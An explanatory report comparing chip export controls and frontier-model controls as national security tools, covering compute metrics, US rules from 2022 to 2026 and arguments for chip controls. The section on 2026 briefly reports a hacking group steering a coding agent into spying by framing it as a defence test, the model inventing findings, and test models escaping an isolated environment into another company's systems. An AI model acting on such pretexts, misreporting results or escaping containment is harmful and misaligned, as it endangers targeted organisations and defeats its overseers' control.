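# AI chips or frontier models: where governments apply national security controls

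## Chips, training runs, weights and running models

Governments that treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security matter have placed most of their controls on the market for AI chips and on frontier models. AI chips are the specialised processors that supply the computing power, or compute, behind modern AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has more recently acted on particular models too. A control point is a place where a government can permit, limit or stop an activity. Whether chips or models make the better control point depends on how companies build AI and on who holds what at each stage.

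### The chip

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a typical AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs it but has no factory that could make it, so TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the processor, which has 80 billion transistors. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. TSMC depends on a few toolmakers. The best known is ASML of the Netherlands, whose most advanced lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns.

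Every firm in this chain has a home government that can forbid it to sell. US rules now cover the factory tools, some of the design software and the memory as well as the finished chip. They also reach chips that never enter the United States, through a "foreign direct product" rule applied by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. Under this rule, a listed chip made abroad falls under US law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also requires a manufacturer that wants to export an advanced logic chip to presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved designer can rebut this presumption by vouching for the chip's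 performance, and an approved packaging firm can do so by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

AI chips are scarce partly because factories can make only a limited number. IFP points out that when supply is tight, each older Nvidia chip made for China takes memory, processor and packaging capacity from newer chips for American buyers. Each chip's running time is also limited, and an hour spent on one customer's job is unavailable to everyone else. An operator can split an H100 into as many as seven smaller units, but these share the chip's capacity without adding to it.

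To decide which chips need a licence, US law uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies). For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the legal definition excludes it. Without sparsity the values are half as large, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes for users of its computing cluster. So:

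TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit calculation gives the same result, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. A data-centre chip is in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800. It is also in that class if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The H100's TPP is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. IFP puts it at almost ten times the threshold, which matches only the 1,600 figure.

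### The data centre and the training run

Developers connect chips by the thousand. In June 2025 the Colossus site of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the related H200s and 30,000 newer chips. Some developers own their data centres, and others rent capacity from cloud companies. A government can require either kind of operator to identify its customers, keep records and report large jobs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates cloud billing records as deployable for this purpose now. Software that analyses power draw and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Ansari also argues more broadly that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, which is part of the case for chip controls.

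Training is the computing that turns code and data into a working model. Engineers first write the model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations. Before training, the model's output is meaningless. Engineers then feed it huge quantities of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The finished parameters are called the weights.

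A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as many, another 4, for a total of 6. Training a model of one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 at its full 16-bit speed would finish in about 34 hours, but in practice it might take a few days because real runs often reach less than half of full speed.

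The same H100 would take about 320 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European Union law presumes a model to have "high impact capabilities". Ten thousand H100s would take about 12 days. A country short of chips can therefore train small models easily but large ones only slowly.

The formula covers the first and traditionally largest part of training. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is trained to favor the behavior that scored well. The formula leaves out the computing these attempts require. Throughout training, the developer holds the code, the data and the unfinished model. A government can deny the developer chips beforehand, or require it to give notice of a large run or test the resulting model.

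### The weights

A training run produces a file containing the model's weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the one-billion-parameter model takes up 2 gigabytes, less than many films. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, so a thousand people can each have the full model. Unlike a stolen chip, stolen weights are still in the owner's possession, so the owner may not notice the theft.

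The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed to license the export of weights in January 2025. It wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that weights in the wrong hands "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The framework required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations, and set security conditions for storing them abroad. It also covered weights trained overseas on US-controlled chips, but exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would write a replacement. A year later, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) found in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that no replacement had appeared.

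A government can order tests, demand better security or forbid a transfer before a developer publishes a model's weights. After publication it can do little, because it would have to find every copy.

### Hosting and use

Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips and runs them, which engineers call inference. The second rule of thumb covers this step:

inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

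The factor is 2 because the model only has to use its parameters, without adjusting them. "Active" matters because many large models route each token through only part of the network. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion for each token needs 20 billion FLOP per token, although the operator must still keep all 100 billion in memory. (For models of this type, the active count belongs in the training formula as well.)

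The one-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, so a token takes 2 billion FLOP and a 500-token answer takes 10¹² FLOP. Training it took as much compute as 120 million such answers. In general, running a model has taken as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. This multiple doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which cancels when one formula is divided by the other.

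To produce one token for one user, the H100 has to read all 2 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds at its 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes only about 2 microseconds. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that each reading of the weights is shared among them, but memory speed is usually still the limit on inference. TPP, the legal measure, doesn't include memory speed, so a chip with a modest TPP can still run finished models well.

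With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and users reach the model over a network. The provider can see who is asking and for what, and can refuse requests, so a government can control access by giving orders to the provider. The 2025 framework put no new limits on this kind of access. The US government went further on 12 June 2026, when it directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The developer of an open-weight model could not carry out such an order, because users run the model on their own or rented machines and the developer cannot cut off their access.

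### The terms of export control

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. A licence requirement can work almost as a ban or as a formality, depending on how BIS reviews applications. The default is refusal under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review has no default outcome. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H100 is within both limits. The seller must show, among other things, that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, and that the buyer will screen people who use the chips remotely.

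*Re-export* means sending an item that is subject to US law from one foreign country to another. A distributor in Singapore that ships H100s to Shenzhen needs an American licence. The 2026 revision applies only to exports from the United States and leaves re-exports to China under a presumption of denial, so the chances of getting a licence for the same chip and customer depend on where the shipment starts. Moving a chip to a new user within one foreign country can also require a licence. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt, BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement covers any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the buyer is located.

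A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country, even if nothing leaves the United States. Letting an engineer inspect a design can count, as can a conversation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* guidance exempts permanent residents and "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees. The rule matters to AI companies because they employ many researchers from abroad. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign staff.

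The *"is-informed" letter* is the quickest of these tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes privately to tell one company that a certain export carries an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs a licence for it. For advanced chips, this power comes from a paragraph in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. An official can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. BIS has used such letters increasingly often, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the published limits. The restriction came by is-informed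 letter and left Nvidia unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of the chips, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer.

### Two aims under one name

"National security" covers two different purposes here, and much of the argument over AI controls is confused because people switch between them.

The first is to hold back a rival state. When it tightened the chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gave as a reason that China wants advanced computing to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. This aim is mostly relative. What counts is how far China's AI lags behind America's and how much computing each side has, so a control that costs the rival a year is worth something even if it leaks. (It is less relative for specific military uses. BIS has also argued that even small numbers of chips would help Chinese military and intelligence services.)

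The second aim is to prevent dangerous use by anyone. The BIS framework of 2025 gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and troubleshooting advice, so that people without expertise could make weapons cheaply. The user's nationality and the size of America's lead hardly matter here, because one malicious group with one capable model is enough to cause the harm, and both may well be American.

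The framework gave both aims as grounds for the same rules, but a measure that serves one may do nothing for the other. A ban on chip sales to China does not stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download. Compulsory safety tests in the United States could stop that release, but they would not slow a Chinese laboratory and might slow its American competitors. The order to Anthropic applied by nationality, which makes sense against a foreign state but did not cover an American who wanted to misuse the two models.

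## Why governments controlled chips first and models later

The United States imposed controls on chips in 2022. It first tried to require licenses for models in January 2025, dropped that attempt four months later, and turned to models again in 2026. A belief about technology that a few officials held before 2022 explains much of this order, and the laws already available to them explain much of the rest.

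### How compute came to look decisive

In the 2010s, many people regarded data as the most important input to AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites early work by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira arguing that even simple methods perform well with enough data. On that view, China was in a strong position because its government collects data on an enormous scale, and an American export agency could do nothing to stop it.

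Scaling laws pointed to compute instead. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs and then use to predict larger ones. After earlier work at the Chinese company Baidu, researchers at OpenAI published the best-known version for language models in 2020. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, and found that it fell smoothly as compute grew:

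loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. The gain was modest for such a large expense, but it was regular, so a developer could estimate the return on a much bigger run before paying for it.

Compute could also stand in for model size and data. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022 DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla models showed how to find the best split. A developer who uses a good split can predict performance fairly well from the amount of compute alone. Other researchers reported "emergent abilities" that appeared only in larger models. Gupta and Reddie argue that these reports made it natural to fear that a rival would cross some threshold, and to focus on denying it the compute needed to do so. Critics objected all along that scale is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice.

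Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought the idea to policymakers. CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* sums up modern AI this way: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan called data, algorithms and computing power the "AI triad". Computer scientists had long used the same division, but Buchanan wanted to show officials which part a government could act on.

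Buchanan gave his answer in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. The compute used in top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. China did well in data and algorithms, but it imported 84% of its chips, and Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90% of the market for chip-making equipment. Compute was therefore the one part of the triad that America and its allies could withhold. Buchanan suggested export controls on chips or on the equipment, and thought equipment was the more promising target. He warned that China's own chip industry might grow faster without Western competition.

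In 2021 Buchanan joined the White House with a few like-minded colleagues. In a late-2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that the 2020 scaling paper and OpenAI's GPT-3 model had convinced them. He was a participant speaking with hindsight, but the 2020 article shows that he held the view at the time. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the group considerable freedom, and it spent 2021 and 2022 taking the controls through the agencies. It finished just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while most of Washington was occupied with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

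### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send certain advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. It also restricted equipment for making such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the aim was to keep foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling. The agency listed military planning, autonomous systems, electronic warfare, weapons design and mass surveillance among its concerns.

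Scaling laws had persuaded the officials, but the public case for the rule did not depend on them. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the justification covered nuclear weapons and code-breaking before very powerful AI, and that the policy made sense without any assumptions about such AI. This made the rule easier to defend when few people expected much from language models.

US officials took a softer approach to chipmaking equipment than to chips. They used the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad. They could have applied the same rule to equipment and imposed something close to a blanket ban, but they negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead.

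The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, so the rule did not cover them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted the present measures, TPP and TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Buchanan said he would have used the density measure from the start.

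The 2023 update also extended the licence requirement from China to more countries of concern. It applied worldwide to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, as BIS later noted. In December 2024 the agency added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment. Each round of rules involved the government more in the global chip trade, and by the end of 2024 it was considering how many chips friendly countries should have.

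### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in the same month as the 2023 chip rule, was the first American measure to single out frontier models by the compute used to train them. Developers had to report to the government on any "dual-use foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. A training run of that size would take almost four months on 10,000 H100s at full speed.

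The order did not require permission to train or release anything. The stated concerns were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Gupta and Reddie point out that the order's trigger was an input, the number of operations used in training, even though the concerns were about effects. An agency can ask a developer before training starts how many operations it plans to perform, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Export officials were also used to numerical limits on performance. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

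### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before that, on 13 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had covered even small numbers of chips, but this one focused on large numbers. BIS explicitly based the rule on the premise of the scaling laws. It wanted to keep clusters big enough to train frontier models, and the resulting weights, in places it considered safe.

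The rule divided the world into three groups, which lawyers and officials came to call tiers.

| Group | Advanced chips | Closed weights trained with 10²⁶ operations or more |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK, Germany and France | Generally no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules | Generally no licence, under security conditions |
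| Most other countries | Small orders without a licence; larger ones up to a national quota; more for vetted data centres | Presumption of denial, except for sites run by companies from the first group |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group. Poland, for example, was not.

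A country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this quota equalled 50,000 H100s, a third of the number at xAI's Colossus site in June 2025. The United States could double the quota for a government that gave it security assurances. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would refuse further licences. A separate exception for small orders allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

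Companies could get far more by having their data centres vetted. A vetted company had an allowance in each country that did not count towards the national quota, and it rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (40,000 H100s) to just over 5 billion in 2027 (320,000 H100s). BIS set these figures to keep vetted companies' clusters about twelve months behind those it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from the allied group could get one authorisation for sites worldwide, but had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power inside the group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

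For this first control on model weights, BIS created ECCN 4E091, an entry in the US list of controlled goods and technology. It set the threshold in computing operations because it considered training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

BIS argued that a foreign developer might copy a model's architecture or code but could not produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. If the chip controls denied it those chips, it could get a frontier model only by obtaining someone else's weights, which the licensing of weights was meant to prevent.

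BIS exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and thought their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. Developers could also train an open-weight model further without coming under the rule, provided the extra training used no more than 25% of the original operations or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. A closed model was also exempt if it was less capable than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal it. The control would therefore have loosened whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, released a better open-weight model.

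### Why the rule fell, and what it left behind

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries "downgraded" to second-tier status. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that industry and allied governments had protested. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggested a further motive, that new chip restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade talks.

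Gupta and Reddie argue that because the government had never defined the harm its compute limits were meant to prevent, nobody had to show that the harm had become less likely before removing them, and the debate turned to industrial advantage. They see the same shift in the December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. Their explanation fits the May announcement, which didn't mention weapons or the control on weights. It doesn't explain why the administration tightened its chip policy in other ways on the same day, warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips and against letting American chips train Chinese models.

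The older controls on chip exports to China remained, as did general "end-use" rules, which require a seller to get a licence if it knows that its product will serve certain forbidden purposes. The worldwide quotas and the licensing of model weights had no practical effect, and with Executive Order 14110 gone, there was no federal duty to report large training runs. Renting computing power was another gap because, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* pointed out, no export control would restrict the supply of cloud computing as such once the rule was formally gone.

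The Diffusion Rule, however, was still law. "Either fix it or don't," said Felice Laird, a trade adviser and former Commerce official, in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Laird would have told clients to comply with the rules as published. A year after the announcement, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the original rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed the classification for model weights only in November 2026, in a rule mainly about rented computing.

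### What turned attention to models in 2026

When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it was relying largely on a forecast that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities much easier. By the spring of 2026, officials had a demonstration of this in computer security.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the group got the model to do 80 to 90% of the tactical work by presenting it as a test of defences. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model made up some of its findings, so people had to check them. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on a simulated attack against a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress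 to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own, without an expert. Someone who finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can break into many systems before anyone repairs them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this kind of ability reportedly prompted the government's June order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models.

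Woodward and Rogoyski are wary of such announcements, because AI companies need enormous investment and alarming claims help advertise their products. They also note that the known attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. But government testers found the same trend as the companies. In a joint British and American assessment published in July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an environment it thought was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

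Chip controls could not address this because American companies had already built the models, and the models ran mostly on chips in the United States.

### The pull of existing institutions

Scaling laws explain why officials cared about compute, but what the government feared was the models. It waited so long to act on them partly for administrative reasons. Export agencies write limits as numbers, license shipments and inspect facilities, and all of these procedures work for chips. Published information generally lies outside US export rules, and BIS relied on that practice when it exempted open weights. To supervise training or release, the government would have needed new expertise and probably new law.

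BIS had the tools to control chips, but not necessarily the staff to use them. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the agency was "chronically underfunded" and that the best argument against the chip controls, which he never heard anyone make, was that the government could not enforce them. Whether or not the existing export control system was adequate, it made chips the easier choice in 2022.

The small number of chip and equipment makers also made control easier. American officials could affect most of the world's supply by regulating a few companies and negotiating with a few friendly governments. China lacked that leverage over advanced chips, and it introduced rules for public generative AI services in August 2023. The European Union designs few AI chips, although the leading lithography firm is in the Netherlands, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models directly. Controlling chips before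 models is therefore mainly an American sequence, and the comparison suggests that governments began with what they could control.

The effect of domestic opposition is harder to judge. The 2022 rule cost Nvidia sales, but the customers were in China and AI was not yet a major political subject. Rules on models fall on American developers and the businesses that use their products. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, after much of the industry campaigned against it. Executive Order 14110, which required only reports, lasted fifteen months. The Diffusion Rule is weaker evidence of opposition to model controls, because it combined the control on weights with chip quotas, and Commerce's complaint about second-tier countries suggests it was objecting to the quotas.

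In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by requiring export licences, the same instrument it had used for chips, so that year's shift did not require a new kind of agency.

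## The case for controlling chips

In 2022 American agencies could control chips more easily than models. Supporters of chip controls think chips were also the right target, and would have been even if models were just as easy to license. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Five of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, one of the largest users of AI chips. The paper considers more than export bans. It argues that a government that knows where the chips are can see who is building powerful AI, direct computing power towards uses it favours and cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

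### Four properties of compute

Compute is *detectable* because frontier AI takes buildings full of chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. It also needs permits and a building that may cover several football fields. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, suggests that China could still hide clusters by running them at aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use would look normal. A satellite photograph of a data centre also doesn't show what the chips inside are computing, so the operator has to report that.

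Compute is *excludable* because anyone who wants to use a chip must own it or rent time on it, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it. Ideas are harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Computing power is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. This let the Diffusion Rule set a national quota equal to 50,000 H100s. No agency could set such a quota for talent, because nobody has a good measure of a country's research ability.

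Finally, a few companies dominate the *supply chain*, and new ones can't enter it quickly. Compute is the only input that Sastry and colleagues rate "high" on all four properties. They rate trained models "high" only on concentration, because few companies can build frontier models, and "low" on detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are their own judgements, but they sum up why this camp prefers to act before a model exists.

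### Where supply is concentrated

Four steps matter most. The market shares here come from Sastry and colleagues and are a few years old.

| Step | Main suppliers | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors | Researchers have built their programs on Nvidia's CUDA software |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020; Samsung had the rest | Advanced plants need ASML's machines |
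| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | Makers must stack memory chips and wire them together vertically |

Google and Amazon now produce growing numbers of their own AI chips, but both companies are American, so the US government's control over chip design would not weaken if Nvidia lost market share to them.

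A country shut out of one step of chipmaking has trouble with the next. China cannot legally buy EUV machines. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022 with older equipment. According to CSIS, it did this by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, which takes longer and gives more chances for error. Memory supply also limits production. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) estimated that Huawei made about 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and cited a forecast that output would fall in 2026 unless Huawei could import more high-bandwidth memory.

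Critics object that a country denied chips will learn to make them. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that controls will help China develop its own AI chips and weaken American leadership. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's "whole-of-nation effort" to do without Western chip technology. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, claims to lead more than 2,000 companies that aim for over 70% self-sufficiency across the industry by 2028. Sastry and colleagues accept that this is a danger. A separate Chinese supply chain would end the concentration of supply that controls depend on.

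Supporters reply that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips anyway. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that Beijing has financed its chip industry through a national fund since 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its industrial plans in 2015. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Senate testimony by Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls to provoke it.

 

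These examples show that China would want its own chips even without controls, but controls may still speed up its progress, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. A better reply is that Huawei already cannot meet demand, so more orders add little to its output while it lacks chipmaking machines and memory.

By this reasoning, controls on chipmaking tools matter at least as much as controls on chips. Feith says finished chips give China compute now, while tools would let it make advanced chips in the future. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) argues that broad chip bans are hastening China's rise, but it also supports keeping the most advanced lithography machines out of China. So the two sides disagree mainly about finished chips. Controls on tools need allies' help, however, and Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese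 suppliers still sell China a great deal. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated long enough for governments to build more ambitious controls into the hardware.

### Relative compute

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given result, but chip controls can still limit a developer's relative capability, which Sastry and colleagues distinguish from absolute capability. If a discovery halves the compute needed to match today's best model, a developer with few chips can match it sooner, while one with many chips can use the same discovery to build something better. The developer with more compute stays ahead as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

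Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes this further. Finding better algorithms requires many experiments, which also use compute, so a lead in chips should turn into a lead in algorithms. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that Huawei will produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about its factories. (China also has imported and smuggled chips.)

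A rough calculation converts such a ratio into time. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. If a rival always has one eleventh as much and grows at the same rate, then:

delay = log 11 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

This estimate falls within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure. But it assumes that each country's best developer has the same share of the national total, which CSIS disputes. CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. China could still put 100,000 chips in one place, enough to match the largest American cluster at the time, and perhaps several times more later. CSIS supports controls because it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, more than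 China could gather.

The relative argument does not require a complete ban. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes selling China a limited number of chips no better than China's own, so that America keeps a fixed advantage. The argument supports controls only as a way to hold back a rival, not as a way to prevent dangerous use, whoever the user is.

### What a delay is worth

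Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Most supporters agree, and FDD says the controls are meant to slow and degrade China's progress, and that they give America time to expand allied supply and improve enforcement.

Computer security is the clearest example of how a country can use that time. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have looked for the same flaws before anyone repaired them. Even a few months' lead matters, because flaws fixed in that time remain fixed after the rival catches up.

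Anthropic also argues that a close race would press companies to release models without careful testing. This argument is less convincing, because a lead over China does not relieve an American company of pressure from its American competitors.

The value of delaying China depends on how AI develops. A one-year lead could grow if models become able to improve themselves with little human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this possibility as central to the debate over technology controls. Without recursive self-improvement, China reaches the same point a year or two later, and America has given up sales in the meantime. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* draws that conclusion and presents a case for looser controls.

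### Chips sold abroad and chips used at home

Supporters say that when supply is tight, exports both give China more chips and leave American developers with fewer. Suppose America has 11 units of compute and China has 1. Making an extra unit for China from spare capacity changes the ratio to 11 to 2, or 5.5 to 1. Moving one of America's units to China instead changes it to 10 to 2, or 5 to 1. Nearly all the damage to America's lead therefore comes from China's gain. America's loss of a unit matters less for the lead than for American developers, who face shorter supply and higher prices.

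The exporter also loses control of a chip once it is sold. AI Frontiers reports that 100 of 103 Chinese models from 2024 were made with American hardware, and notes that buyers of American chips don't have to run American models on them.

Nvidia's defenders answer that lost sales mean less money for research. Brookings argues that controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and that Chinese chips would replace theirs. Supporters of controls usually reply that Nvidia can sell everything it makes to other customers. Its revenue reached $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, about 90% of it from data centres, according to *But China?* (O'Byrne, 2026). This reply is strong during a shortage but will be weak if supply catches up with demand. It also does little to address the losses of American toolmakers, whose Chinese orders go to Dutch and Japanese competitors.

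Feith also replies that chips sold to China help Chinese companies compete with American sellers of cloud services, models and applications. This argument doesn't depend on a chip shortage.

### Developers outside domestic law

Congress can require an American company to test its models, but it has no such power over a laboratory in Hangzhou. Chip controls can still affect that laboratory because it needs chips. Supporters see this as the main advantage of chip controls over model rules.

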